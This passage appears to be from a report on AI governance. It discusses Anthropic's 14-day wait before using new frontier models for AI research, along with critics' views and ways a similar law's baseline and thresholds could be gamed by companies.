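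Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure, though Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait. Häggström (2026) harshly criticises the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique.

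How well the proposed law worked would depend on how it defined "significantly greater" and which model it used as the baseline. Suppose a lead of 5 points on some index counts as significant, and a company finishes a new model every month, each 3 points better than the last. If the law compared each model with its predecessor, none would ever have to wait. The same would happen if it compared each model with the best one already in use for research, because the company could put each new model to use at once and so raise the baseline for the next. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, much as Anthropic's earlier policy used the last fully assessed model. The first new model would then be 3 points ahead and exempt, but the second would be 6 points ahead and would have to wait.

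Anthropic's own 14-day rule has a different trigger. It covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as Häggström quotes it, so even a small advance counts. That avoids the problem of steps too small to count, but it raises the question of whose frontier the model has to advance. If it meant the whole industry's, a company slightly behind its rivals would never have to wait. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the rule exempts safety and security work, so a new model can be used for that work from the first day. Some research makes models both safer and more capable, so Anthropic has to decide whether it counts as safety work.

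Lifland forecasts a two-month delay, assuming that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. If companies could divide a large improvement into steps that did not count as significant, the delay might be close to zero.
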